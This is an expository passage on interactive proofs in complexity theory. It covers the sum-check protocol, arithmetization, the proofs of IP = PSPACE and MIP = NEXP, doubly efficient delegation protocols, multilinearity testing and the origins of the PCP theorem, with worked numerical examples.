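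### Why the questions come one after another

The verifier in this protocol announces every random number as soon as it draws it, whereas in the test for non-isomorphic graphs it had to hide a coin toss from the prover. Its protection comes entirely from the order of the messages. If it had announced the point 10 in advance, the prover in the example would have sent 5 + 11x + 91x². The merged claim would then have been 24, which is true, so the prover could have answered every later question honestly and the verifier would have accepted the false value 17.

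So the verifier cannot send all its random numbers at the start. It cannot save them for the end either, because the later polynomials concern matrices that depend on the earlier numbers. If it did, the prover would have to answer for every possible sequence of numbers, which would require exponentially long messages.

Lund and colleagues note that a general method can cut the number of rounds of any interactive proof by a constant factor, so for every ε > 0 some version of the permanent protocol takes at most εN rounds. To their knowledge, the permanent protocol was the first interactive proof that seemed to need a number of rounds that grows with the input.

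Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, calculate how removing rounds increases the number of coin tosses. Suppose the prover sends a message of at most l bits and the verifier then tosses coins to test it. To reverse the order, the verifier repeats the test until any particular false message passes with probability at most 1/2^(l+3). There are fewer than 2^(l+1) possible messages, so if the coins come first, the chance that some false message would pass is at most 1/4. The prover can therefore safely see the coins before sending its message. Each reversal multiplies the number of coin tosses by roughly l, so a conversation of m moves becomes one of two moves with about l^(m−1) coin tosses. This is polynomial for a fixed m, but in the permanent protocol m grows with N, and the number of coin tosses grows faster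 than any polynomial.

A version of the permanent protocol with a fixed number of rounds would give every problem in coNP a proof with a fixed number of rounds. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos had shown that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, and *Arthur-Merlin Games* (1988) derives this directly from the reversal of moves. To prove a statement of the form "there is a y such that for every z the test passes", the prover would send y and then use the fixed number of further rounds to prove the rest, which is a coNP statement. Reversing the moves would reduce the conversation to one set of coin tosses followed by one answer. Babai notes that any problem with such a two-move proof can also be stated as "for every x there is a y that passes". Every question that starts with "there is" and then "for every" could therefore be restated in the opposite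 order, and further alternations would add nothing. Most theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse, so they expect no such protocol.

Selman and Sengupta asked whether any number of rounds between constant and linear could be enough for coNP. They showed that even (log n)^k rounds, for some fixed k, would be too few unless the exponential hierarchy, the counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy for exponentially long strings, collapses to its third level. Such a collapse would contradict fewer beliefs than a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, so this is weaker evidence against these protocols. The result does not rule out protocols with, say, √n rounds.

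### What the honest prover must be able to compute

The soundness proof puts no limit on the prover's power, so the verifier is safe against a prover of any strength. Completeness requires an honest prover that can compute permanents. It has to state permanents in an Expand step, and in a Shrink step it has to compute r + 1 coefficients, which amounts to computing r + 1 permanents. Knowing perm(A) in advance is not enough, because the verifier's random numbers create matrices that the prover has never seen.

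Some imbalance of power between prover and verifier is unavoidable. Goldreich (2018) points out in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that if the honest prover ran in polynomial time, the verifier would not need it, because running both sides of the conversation would itself be a fast randomized algorithm for the problem. An exception is a prover that already knows something hard to find, such as a 3-coloring of a large graph.

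It is less clear whether the imbalance has to be this large. A claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment belongs to coNP, yet to prove it with this protocol, the prover must compute #P-complete functions, which are at least as hard as anything in the polynomial hierarchy. Lund and colleagues asked whether another protocol could prove such a claim with a prover that only answers whether given formulas are satisfiable. Babai asked a weaker version of the question, allowing a prover with the power of any level of the polynomial hierarchy. Beame and Lowd still listed the prover power needed for coNP as an open problem in 2004. *A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP* (2017) gives a different protocol whose honest prover solves problems in PP, the class of questions that ask whether more than half of all candidates pass a test. Such a prover is still powerful, because a machine that can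 get answers to these questions can find the exact number of passing candidates by repeatedly halving the range of possible counts.

### A program in place of the prover

If a program under test takes the prover's place, the protocol becomes what Blum and Kannan called a program checker. The program only has to supply permanents modulo p. When the verifier needs the polynomial for a Shrink step, it queries the program for the permanents at x = 0, 1, …, r and computes the coefficients itself.

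The checker catches both of the faulty programs that looked consistent on every line. The program that adds 1 to every permanent returns 17 for the 3×3 matrix above, and 5 and 7 for C and D. But 1·5 + 2·7 is 19, so the checker finds the fault at the first Expand step. The program that computes determinants by mistake returns 10 for the matrix, and −2 and −6 for C and D, but 1·(−2) + 2·(−6) is −14. Row expansion without minus signs distinguishes the permanent from the determinant because only the permanent satisfies it all the way down to the single entries.

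The checker may report a fault even when the program is right about A, because the program may be wrong about another matrix that the checker creates. The report is then true of the program but leaves the user without an answer for A. The checker never reports a fault in a program that is right on every input, because such a program behaves exactly like the honest prover. Even if the user cares only about matrices of zeros and ones, the program must also handle smaller matrices with arbitrary entries modulo p, because the checker will query it on them.

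The checker has two advantages over the earlier test, which works up one matrix size at a time. It can check a single answer without first testing the program on large random samples. It also works when the program changes between questions, for instance because someone has tampered with it, since the soundness bound covers adaptive provers.

A prover could hand over such a program as its proof. Suppose that for each matrix size, a circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) with only polynomially many gates computed permanents modulo p. The prover could send the circuit in a single message, and the verifier would run the whole protocol against it. The verifier would not have to trust the circuit, because the error bound for a lying prover also applies to a faulty circuit. Nobody knows whether circuits that small exist for the permanent. Lund and colleagues call such proofs "publishable" because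 a reader can check them years later with fresh coin tosses, without the prover's help. They conclude that if #P has circuits of polynomial size, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has a publishable proof. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) builds a formal proof system on the same idea, using a closely related protocol for logical formulas. A proof in that system includes a prime, a certificate that it is prime, and a circuit that supplies the prover's replies.

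## How did the method grow from counting problems to all of PSPACE?

The permanent protocol applies to other counting problems only through Valiant's theorem, and the matrices this requires can be enormous. Babai retells the discovery as a fable in which Merlin must convince King Arthur that 150 knights cannot sit around a table so that all neighbors tolerate each other, and the matrix Merlin sends has 103,680,300 rows.

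According to Babai, it was "immediately clear" that the proof did not need Valiant's theorem. Lund and colleagues credit Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, with protocols that count the solutions of a logical formula directly. These protocols work much like the permanent protocol, except that the polynomial comes from the formula instead of a matrix.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A logical formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace

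- "not a" by 1 − a,
- "a and b" by ab.

Arithmetization translates a logical formula into a polynomial. The formula "x or y" is false only when both x and y are false, so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. Like the polynomials that Beaver and Feigenbaum used to hide a private input, this polynomial agrees with the formula at 0 and 1 but is also defined at other numbers. At the four 0/1 inputs it gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, the number of ways to make the formula true. At x = 5 and y = 7 it gives −23, which has no logical meaning but is useful to the verifier.

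The degree of the polynomial is at most the length of the formula. The verifier doesn't multiply out the brackets, so the polynomial also takes about as much space as the formula, and the verifier can quickly evaluate it at any point. The verifier needs the formula itself, because two formulas with the same truth table can give different polynomials. For example, "x" becomes x and "x and x" becomes x². These agree at 0 and 1, but at 5 they give 5 and 25.

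The number of 3-colorings of a graph can be written in this way without any matrix. Give each vertex two variables, a and b, and let three of their four combinations stand for the colors. The factor 1 − ab rules out the fourth. Two variables a and a′ are equal exactly when aa′ + (1 − a)(1 − a′) is 1, so the condition that two neighboring vertices have different colors becomes

1 − (aa′ + (1 − a)(1 − a′))·(bb′ + (1 − b)(1 − b′)).

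The product of all these conditions is 1 for a valid coloring and 0 for any other 0/1 input, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number of 3-colorings. For a graph of 100 vertices with at most 10 neighbors each, the product is a polynomial in 200 variables, with degree at most 11 in each.

### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in n variables X₁, …, Xₙ, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the values of g at the 2ⁿ inputs of zeros and ones add up to K. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p. The sum-check protocol removes one variable per round.

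1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X₁). If it is honest, s(X₁) is the sum of g over all 0/1 values of the other variables, with X₁ left open.
2. The verifier rejects if s has degree above d or if s(0) + s(1) differs from K. Otherwise it draws a random number r₁ and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim is now that g(r₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), summed over the remaining variables, gives s(r₁). The two repeat the first two steps for X₂, then X₃, and so on.
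4. After n rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result matches the last claim.

For "x or y", the polynomial is g(X, Y) = X + Y − XY and the claimed sum is 3. The prover adds g(X, 0) = X and g(X, 1) = 1 and sends X + 1. The verifier checks that the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3, then draws the value 5 for X. The new claim is that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The verifier draws 7 for Y, which gives 5 − 28 = −23, or 78 modulo 101. It then computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 directly, gets the same value, and accepts.

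Suppose instead that the prover claims the sum is 4. It cannot send the true polynomial X + 1, so it might send 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. At X = 5 this gives 11 instead of 6. To support 11, the prover might send 5 + Y, because 5 + 6 = 11. At Y = 7 this gives 12, but g(5, 7) is −23, so the verifier rejects. Each false polynomial was linear and agreed with the true one at only one point, so modulo 101 the prover had at most a 2/101 chance of success.

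As in the permanent protocol, a false claim forces the prover to send a false polynomial, and the next claim is then true with probability at most d/p. Over n rounds, the soundness error is at most nd/p. Arora and Barak instead bound the probability that the verifier catches a false claim, which is at least (1 − d/p)ⁿ. They choose a prime p between 2ⁿ and 2²ⁿ so that it is larger than any possible count.

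To show that the graph above has no 3-coloring, the prover claims that the count is 0. It sends 200 polynomials with at most 12 coefficients each, for a total of at most 2,400 numbers. With a prime above 2²⁰⁰, the soundness error is below 10⁻⁵⁶. Since every #P count equals the number of solutions to some formula, the same protocol works for all of #P, and Toda's theorem extends this to the polynomial hierarchy.

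### Quantified formulas and the growth of the degree

A quantified formula puts "for all" or "there is" in front of each variable, in any order, so it is either true or false. For example, "for all x there is a y such that x and y are equal" is true. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in the 1970s that deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Showing that the problem is in PSPACE is easy, since a machine can evaluate the formula by trying both values of each variable in turn and reusing its memory.

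For the other direction, consider a machine with m bits of memory, which stops within 2ᵐ steps if it stops at all. The claim that it gets from state s to state t within 2ᵏ steps is true if there is a midpoint u such that it gets from s to u, and from u to t, each within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Writing out both halves would double the formula at every level, giving 2¹⁰⁰ copies for m = 100. A "for all" avoids this: there is a u such that for all pairs (a, b), if (a, b) is (s, u) or (u, t), then the machine gets from a to b within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. This formula contains the shorter claim only once. After m halvings, the remaining claim is about a single step, which a short formula can express.

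One can also read this as a game in which one player names the midpoint and the other picks which half to dispute. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) builds its proof of IP = PSPACE around a randomized version of this game. Two provers in a debate can play such a game directly, without polynomials, but a single prover has no opponent to find the false half.

For a single prover, Shamir turned the quantifiers into arithmetic as well. "There is an x" becomes the sum p(0) + p(1), which is nonzero when at least one of the two values is. "For all x" becomes the product p(0)·p(1), which is nonzero only when both values are. A true formula has a positive value and a false one has the value 0. In the example, the polynomial for "x and y are equal" is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Summing over y gives (1 − x) + x = 1, and multiplying the values at x = 0 and x = 1 gives 1, so "for all x there is a y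 equal to x" is true. With the quantifiers swapped, the formula becomes "there is an x that equals every y", which is false. The product over y is (1 − x)·x, which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the sum over x is 0.

The verifier could check a product much like a sum, using s(0)·s(1) instead of s(0) + s(1), but products raise the degree. The polynomial for "x and y are equal" has degree 1 in x, while its product over y is x − x², which has degree 2. Each "for all" after x can double the degree in x, so 30 of them can raise it to 2³⁰, about a billion. An honest prover would then have to send about a billion coefficients. This number can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time verifier could not read them all.

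Babai and Fortnow's description of #P shows how closely counting depends on keeping the degrees of polynomials low. They considered programs that build polynomials one instruction at a time, by adding, multiplying, or substituting 0 or 1 for a variable. The k-th instruction may multiply the results of instructions i and j only if i + j is less than k. This rule keeps the degree at most k, whereas unrestricted multiplication could square a polynomial repeatedly, doubling its degree each time. The functions these programs compute are exactly those in #P. The description also simplified the proof of Toda's theorem, but Babai notes that the methods could not handle the degrees of quantified formulas.

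### Shamir's repair: new names for old variables

Shamir kept the degree low by rewriting the formula before turning it into a polynomial. After each "for all", he introduced a fresh copy of every variable that came earlier and used the copies from then on. Take the formula

there is an x, for all y, for all z: φ(x, y, z),

where φ has no quantifiers. If φ has degree 1 in x, the two products can raise this to 4. The rewritten formula is

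there is an x, for all y, there is an x′ equal to x, for all z, there are x″ equal to x′ and y″ equal to y: φ(x″, y″, z).

The new formula is true exactly when the original is, because each copy must have the same value as its original variable. The variable x now occurs only in the condition that x′ equals x, where it has degree 1. Only the product over y lies between that condition and the place where x was introduced, so the degree in x is at most 2. The degree in x′ is at most 3, because the product over z contributes 2 and the condition that x′ equals x contributes 1. Adding more quantifiers at the end would not change either bound. By Babai's count, every polynomial in the protocol has a degree at most proportional to the length of the original formula.

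This rewriting makes the formula longer. With 30 consecutive "for all" quantifiers, the second requires one copied variable, the third two, and so on up to 29 for the last, which adds 435 variables in total. Each copy requires another round of sum-check. In general, the rewriting at most squares the formula's length, so the length stays polynomial.

### Shen's repair: make the polynomial linear again

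Adding a copy has a simple effect on the polynomial. Suppose p(x) is the polynomial for the rest of the formula. Requiring an x′ equal to x, and using x′ in place of x, gives the sum over x′ = 0 and x′ = 1 of

(xx′ + (1 − x)(1 − x′))·p(x′).

At x′ = 0 the bracket is 1 − x and at x′ = 1 it is x, so the sum is

(1 − x)·p(0) + x·p(1).

Alexander Shen's simplified proof, published in 1992, applies this expression directly as an operator, without adding variables to the formula. The operator in effect replaces every power of x in p with x itself, so the result is linear in x and has the same values as p at 0 and 1. For example, 3x² + 2x + 1 becomes 5x + 1, and both equal 1 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1. Arora and Barak describe Shamir's and Shen's versions as essentially the same protocol.

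Shen's method first makes the polynomial for φ linear in every variable. Applying the last quantifier removes one variable and can raise the degree in each of the others to 2. The method then makes the polynomial linear again before applying the next quantifier.

The verifier works through these operations from the outermost inward. For the linear operator, it starts with the claim that (1 − r)·p(0) + r·p(1) equals v, where r is the value already drawn for x. It asks the prover for p as a polynomial in x and receives a polynomial s. It checks that (1 − r)·s(0) + r·s(1) equals v, then draws a new value for x and continues with the claim that p and s agree at that value.

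Suppose a prover claims that the false formula "there is an x that equals every y" has value 1, modulo 101. The true product over y is x − x², which the operator turns into 0. The table shows one possible conversation in which the verifier catches the lie.

| Operation | Verifier's check | Prover sends | True polynomial | Value drawn | Claimed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is an x | s(0) + s(1) = 1 | x | 0 | x = 5 | 5 | 0 |
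| make linear in x | −4·s(0) + 5·s(1) = 5 | x² | x − x² | x = 7 | 49 | 59 |
| for all y | s(0)·s(1) = 49 | 7 | 13y − 6 | y = 10 | 7 | 23 |

The prover passes every check on its polynomials, but at the end the verifier computes xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) at x = 7 and y = 10, gets 124, which is 23 modulo 101, and rejects. The three rounds involve polynomials of degree at most 1, 2 and 1, so no prover strategy has more than a 4/101 chance of success.

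For a formula with n variables, the method uses n(n + 1)/2 linearization operators and n quantifiers. Each takes one round, so a formula with 30 variables needs 495 rounds. If φ has degree at most d in each variable, the first n operators act on polynomials of degree at most d, the remaining operators act on polynomials of degree at most 2, and the quantifiers act on polynomials of degree at most 1. Adding these degrees over all rounds and dividing by the prime p bounds the soundness error by n(n + d)/p. For n = 30, d = 10 and p near one billion, the bound is about one in a million.

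### Which prime to use

Multiplication also makes the values very large. If an inner part of the formula has the value 2, each "for all" can square it, and after 30 squarings it has about 323 million digits. Working modulo a prime keeps the numbers short, but a true formula would look false if its positive value happened to be a multiple of the prime.

The honest prover therefore picks a prime that does not divide the value and sends it with a proof that it is prime. Babai notes that, for a formula of length n above 5, the primes below 2ⁿ cannot all divide the value, so one of them will always work. The value is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and the product of those primes is larger. For n = 6, the primes below 64 multiply to about 1.2×10²³, while 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8×10¹⁹.

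Letting the prover choose the prime does not help it cheat, because a false formula has value 0 modulo every prime. The verifier only has to reject primes that are too small for the error bound. This excludes relatively few primes, so for long formulas a suitable one remains.

Shen's operator also allows a simpler solution. We can translate "there is an x" in the same way as "or", into p(0) + p(1) − p(0)·p(1), which keeps every value at 0/1 inputs equal to 0 or 1. This can double the degree, as a product does, but the operator reduces it again. A true formula then has the value 1 modulo any prime, so the prime only has to be large enough for soundness.

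### Why one prover cannot prove more than PSPACE

Shamir's and Shen's protocols show that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof. The converse, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, was already known, and Babai attributes it to an earlier result of Christos Papadimitriou. It holds even though the definition places no limit on what the prover can compute.

Given a verifier and an input, a machine with polynomial memory can calculate the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16* (2007) first converts the protocol into one whose coin tosses the prover can see, but the calculation also works with hidden coins. All possible conversations form a tree that branches at each message.

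- At the end of a conversation, count the sequences of coin tosses that would make the verifier send exactly these messages and then accept.
- Where the verifier speaks, add up the counts of the branches, because the coins determine which one it takes.
- Where the prover speaks, take the largest count, because the prover can choose its best reply.

Dividing the count at the root by the total number of coin sequences gives the best prover's success probability. If this probability is at least 2/3, the answer is "yes", and if it is at most 1/3, the answer is "no".

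Suppose the test for non-isomorphic graphs is run on two isomorphic graphs with four vertices. The verifier picks one of the 2 graphs and one of 24 shuffles, so there are 48 equally likely outcomes. Each shuffled copy arises equally often from both graphs, so the prover is right for half of the outcomes that lead to that copy, whichever graph it names. It is therefore right for 24 of the 48 outcomes, which gives the soundness error of 1/2 found earlier.

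The tree has exponentially many branches, but the machine explores them one at a time. It needs to store only the current conversation and one running total or maximum for each message in it. The conversation has polynomially many messages of polynomial length, and each total or maximum has polynomially many digits. The machine therefore uses polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time.

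Together, the two directions establish IP = PSPACE. A machine that decides a PSPACE problem can be changed to report the opposite answer, so if a problem's "yes" answers have interactive proofs, its "no" answers do too. In Shamir's protocol, the verifier reveals every coin toss immediately and the honest prover always succeeds, so any interactive proof can be replaced by one with both properties. Theorists had already shown that each of these properties can be guaranteed, but by more complicated arguments.

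### From an all-powerful prover to a polynomial-time one

By the same calculation, an honest prover in any interactive proof can find its best reply at each turn in polynomial memory, so it needs at most PSPACE power. In the protocols for quantified formulas it does need this much, since it must know whether an arbitrary quantified formula is true. For counting, it needs #P power. In the coloring example, computing the coefficients of the first message directly means adding up 2¹⁹⁹ terms for each of 12 values of X₁.

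As with the permanent, a small circuit that computed the prover's answers could be published as a proof. Arora and Barak show that every PSPACE problem would have such a proof if PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits. But nobody expects PSPACE to have circuits this small, and in practice a prover has to be an ordinary computer.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore turned to problems that a computer can already solve in polynomial time. The full version of their paper, *Delegating Computation* (2017), describes a server that runs a long computation for a client and then proves that the result is correct. The server does polynomial work, while the client's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, calls protocols like this one "doubly efficient". They remain sound even against a prover with unlimited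 computing power.

The computation is a layered circuit in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Each layer has a low-degree polynomial that gives any gate's value when evaluated at the bits of that gate's number. This polynomial is called a low-degree extension of the layer's list of values. For example, 3 + 4x is a low-degree extension of the list (3, 7), because it equals 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1.

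Suppose a circuit takes the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the first pair and the second pair, and multiplies the sums. The sums are 3 and 7, and the output is 21. The extension of the inputs is 1 + 2x + y, where x selects the pair and y selects the number within it. The server claims that the output is 21 and sends 3 + 4x for the layer of sums. The client checks that 3·7 = 21 and draws x = 5, where the polynomial gives 23. Each gate's value is the sum of the two inputs below it, at y = 0 and y = 1, and this rule also holds for the polynomials at x = 5, although the circuit has no gate 5. The server sends 11 + y for those inputs, and the client checks that 11 + 12 = 23. The client then draws y = 7, where the polynomial gives 18, and confirms this value from the inputs by computing 1 + 2·5 + 7 = 18.

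A general circuit can connect gates in any pattern, so the protocol writes each gate's value as a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below, with an extra polynomial that picks out the pair feeding the gate. Sum-check reduces a claim about one layer to claims about two points in the next layer down, which the client merges into one as in the permanent protocol. For a layer of about a million gates, each gate number has 20 bits, so the sum has 40 variables and sum-check takes 40 rounds. The sum has only polynomially many terms, so the server can compute it in polynomial time.

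The client must take part in these rounds for every layer, which limits the method to shallow circuits. Goldreich states the theorem for circuits whose depth (the number of layers) is at most nearly linear in the input length n. A machine with logarithmic memory must also be able to generate the circuit, so that its wiring has a regular description. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to the depth times log n, and the client's time is nearly linear in n plus the depth. If each step of an n²-step computation depends on the one before, writing it out directly gives a circuit of depth about n², and checking it this way would take the client about n² time.

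In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum removed the limit on depth for computations that use little memory. Their protocol applies to every problem solvable in polynomial time with memory s below √n. In outline, the prover supplies the contents of the machine's memory at intermediate steps, and the verifier checks the segments between them together, which takes less work than checking each one separately. Apart from small factors, the verifier's time is n + s²·n^δ, where δ can be any positive constant. The number of rounds is constant for each δ, but smaller values require many more rounds. With memory n^0.4 and δ = 0.1, the second term is n^0.9, so the verifier spends most of its time reading the input.

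Neither theorem contains the other. The 2008 theorem allows computations that use a lot of memory if they can run in parallel, while the 2016 theorem allows long sequential computations if they use little memory. In 2018 Goldreich called them the most general results known. He and Guy Rothblum had also found simpler protocols for particular problems, such as showing that, for fixed t, a graph has no set of t vertices all joined to one another. One of these protocols turns a claim about the number of such sets into a claim about smaller sets in a related graph, and repeats this until the count is trivial.

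Only problems solvable in nearly linear memory can have doubly efficient proofs. The verifier has time to read only a nearly linear number of symbols, so the tree calculation above solves any problem with such a proof in nearly linear memory. Goldreich lists as an open question whether every problem solvable in both polynomial time and linear memory has a doubly efficient proof. The 2016 theorem would cover this case if its s² could be reduced to s.

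Every polynomial-time computation becomes checkable if the verifier only needs protection against cheaters with limited computing power. Protocols with this weaker guarantee are called arguments. Joe Kilian's construction gives them in a constant number of rounds, assuming that nobody can efficiently find two inputs to which a certain hash function gives the same output. Proving without any assumption that a protocol resists polynomial-size circuits but not unlimited cheaters would also prove that PSPACE contains problems without polynomial-size circuits, which nobody has done. This follows because the tree calculation finds the unlimited cheater's best replies in polynomial memory.

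## How did the same polynomials lead to multi-prover proofs and the PCP theorem?

With a single prover, no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. This limit comes from calculating the prover's best reply at each point of the conversation separately. This method fails for two provers who cannot communicate, because a prover that has received the same questions in two different conversations must reply the same way in both. The known limit for several provers was therefore higher, at NEXP. Apon sketches the argument in *Lecture 26*, where an exponentially long proof lists every reply that each prover would give, and the check runs the verifier on every sequence of coin tosses. In January 1990 Babai and colleagues showed that two provers reach this limit, so MIP = NEXP.

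### A solution too long to read

A NEXP problem asks whether some exponentially long solution passes a check. Babai and colleagues put all such problems into one form. The solution is a list of 2ˢ true-or-false values, where X(b) is the value at the s-bit address b. The check is whether these values satisfy every clause in a list, such as "X(b₁) or not X(b₂) or X(b₃)". There may be exponentially many clauses, but a polynomial-time procedure can tell whether a given clause is on the list.

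For s = 100, the solution has about 10³⁰ values and there are more than 10⁹¹ possible clauses. A verifier that can look up individual values can check any one clause quickly. But if the solution violates only one clause, random checks will almost certainly miss it.

The provers therefore store a longer table. A polynomial is multilinear if it has degree at most 1 in each variable. For any list of 2ˢ values, exactly one multilinear polynomial A in s variables agrees with the list when the variables are 0 or 1. The extended table contains its values at all points whose coordinates range from 0 to N − 1, for some large N. For example, the values 1, 0, 0 and 1 at the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 give

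A(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy = 1 − x − y + 2xy,

so the entry at (3, 5) is 23. If the last of the four values changes from 1 to 0, the polynomial becomes (1 − x)(1 − y) and the entry at (3, 5) becomes 8. The two polynomials differ by xy, so changing one value of the solution changes every entry where neither x nor y is 0. With N = 1,000, that is 99.8 percent of the table.

The clauses also become a polynomial. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the stored values at the three addresses, the solution violates "X(b₁) or not X(b₂) or X(b₃)" exactly when (1 − a₁)·a₂·(1 − a₃) is 1. A second polynomial arithmetizes the procedure for recognizing clauses, with extra variables for the procedure's steps. It is 1 for clauses on the list and 0 for all others. The product of the two polynomials is 1 for each violated clause on the list and 0 otherwise, so the solution is correct if the products for all possible clauses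 add up to 0.

An invalid table might contain values other than 0 and 1, which could let positive and negative terms cancel. Babai and colleagues prevent this by squaring every term and adding the square of a(a − 1) for each stored value a, which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. The total is then a sum of squares of whole numbers, which is 0 only if every square is 0.

This trick fails modulo a prime, since 1² + 10² is 0 modulo 101. For finite fields, Babai and colleagues multiply the terms by 1, ξ, ξ² and so on before adding them, where the verifier picks ξ at random. For example, the terms 3, 0, 98 and 0 add up to 0 modulo 101, but the weighted sum 3 + 98ξ² is 0 only when ξ is 1 or 100. If the field has more than twice as many elements as there are terms, a list that is not all zeros passes with probability at most 1/2, and the verifier can repeat the draw to lower that probability.

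Sum-check then reduces the claim about the whole sum to one evaluation at a random point. To check that evaluation, the verifier looks up three entries in the extended table, at addresses whose coordinates are random numbers instead of bits. Sum-check requires a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier has only if the table is multilinear.

### The test on random lines

The verifier can make sure that the table is *close* to multilinear. It cannot check that the entire table is multilinear, because it can read only a tiny part of the table, and a table with one altered entry would pass almost any test.

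If all coordinates of the table except one are fixed and that one runs from 0 to N − 1, the entries along this line must be values of a linear function, so any two determine the rest. The verifier picks many random lines in each of the s directions, reads several random points on each line, and rejects if the entries do not fit a linear function. The lines must be parallel to the axes, although Apon's notes describe lines in arbitrary directions. Along the diagonal x = y, the multilinear polynomial xy becomes x², so a correct table for this polynomial would fail the test.

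Call a line wrong if every linear function disagrees with the table on more than a fraction δ of its points. Babai and colleagues proved that if less than a fraction ε of the lines in each direction are wrong, the table agrees with some multilinear polynomial on all but a fraction

3s²(ε + δ + 1/N)

of its points, provided that ε, δ and 1/N are small enough compared with s. Take s = 10, N = one million, and ε and δ both one in a million. The table then agrees with a multilinear polynomial on all but 0.09 percent of its points. To establish that the lines meet this condition, with less than a 0.01 percent chance of error, their test reads ten million points on each of ten million lines in each direction. That is about 10¹⁵ entries out of 10⁶⁰. The number grows only polynomially with s, but the test is far from practical. Mario Szegedy soon found a more efficient one with a simpler proof.

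The proof builds up from lines to planes and then to spaces of more dimensions, combining linear pieces that agree on most points. Small errors could grow at each stage. To prevent this, the proof shows that if the table agrees with a multilinear polynomial g on at least half of the points, it disagrees with g on only a small set. If there were many points of disagreement, a combinatorial lemma shows that many lines would connect them to points of agreement. But on most lines, the table is close to a single linear function, which either equals g on that line or agrees with it at no more than one point, so there can be few such connections. The proof can therefore reduce the error again before adding the next dimension.

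The rest of the protocol works if the table is only close to a multilinear polynomial. Two different multilinear polynomials in s variables agree on at most a fraction s/N of the points, so only one such polynomial can be close to the table. The last step of sum-check looks up three entries, each at a uniformly random point. If the table differs from that polynomial on 0.09 percent of the points, at least one of the three entries is wrong with probability at most 0.27 percent.

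The test doesn't show which multilinear polynomial the table contains. This is a serious gap when testing a program for the permanent, because the program may compute a different low-degree function. Here any satisfying assignment is acceptable, and sum-check establishes whether the stored assignment satisfies the clauses.

### Why the second prover makes the table fixed

The argument assumes the table is fixed before the verifier queries it. A single prover could wait until sum-check produces its random point and then invent three entries that satisfy the final equation.

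The second prover rules this out, just as it does when two provers replace a program for the permanent. The first prover supplies both the sum-check polynomials and the table entries, and the verifier also asks the second prover one of its table questions, chosen at random. Over many repetitions, a first prover that does not answer from a fixed table will almost certainly be caught. Its sum-check messages don't need to be checked this way, because sum-check is sound even when the prover adapts.

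Unlike IP = PSPACE, this theorem shows without any unproven conjecture that some problems with no polynomial-time algorithm have interactive proofs. P might still equal PSPACE, but NEXP is known to contain problems outside both P and NP. Babai and colleagues note that these were the first provably intractable problems with efficient proofs of this kind. They add that "intractable" here refers only to deterministic algorithms, because nobody had ruled out that a randomized machine like the verifier could solve every NEXP problem in polynomial time.

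The honest provers need a lot of computing power. For a problem solvable in exponential time, exponential-time provers are enough, since each can simulate the same computation. A NEXP problem may have many solutions, and the provers have to store the same one, for example the first in alphabetical order. The best bound Babai and colleagues knew on the power this takes was that of an exponential-time machine that can also get answers to NP questions about exponentially long inputs.

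### From two provers to a written proof

Since the second prover only keeps the first consistent, a written table can do the same job because its entries are fixed before the verifier reads them. The honest prover writes down the extended solution and every polynomial the verifier might need during sum-check, and the verifier looks up the entries it needs. MIP = NEXP therefore also implies that every problem in NEXP has an exponentially long written proof that a verifier can check by reading polynomially many places.

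Problems in NP already have short proofs that a verifier can read in full, but the same method promised to let the verifier read far fewer places in a proof, rather than polynomially many. O'Donnell recounts that researchers tried limiting the verifier's memory and running time before they settled on limiting the number of random bits it uses and the number of proof bits it reads. PCP[r, q] is the class of problems for which some verifier uses at most a constant times r random bits and reads at most a constant times q bits of the proof. The verifier must always accept a correct proof of a true statement, and it must accept any purported proof of a false statement with probability at most 1/2.

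| Work | Problems | Random bits | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1990) | NEXP | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy (1991) | NP | a power of log n | a power of log n |
| Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy (1991) | NP | log n · log log n | log n · log log n |
| Arora and Safra (1992) | NP | log n | (log n)^(0.5+ε), for any ε > 0 |
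| Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy (1992) | NP | log n | constant |

The figures follow O'Donnell's history, and all hold up to constant factors. O'Donnell warns that his account probably contains some inaccuracies.

### Transparent proofs

The multilinear method makes the proof too long when applied directly to NP. A solution with a million values has 20-bit addresses, so its extension has 20 variables. Each variable must take at least about 20² = 400 values for the protocol to work, so the table has 400²⁰ entries, or about 10⁵². In general, a solution of length L gives a table of length L raised to a power proportional to log log L, which is slightly more than polynomial.

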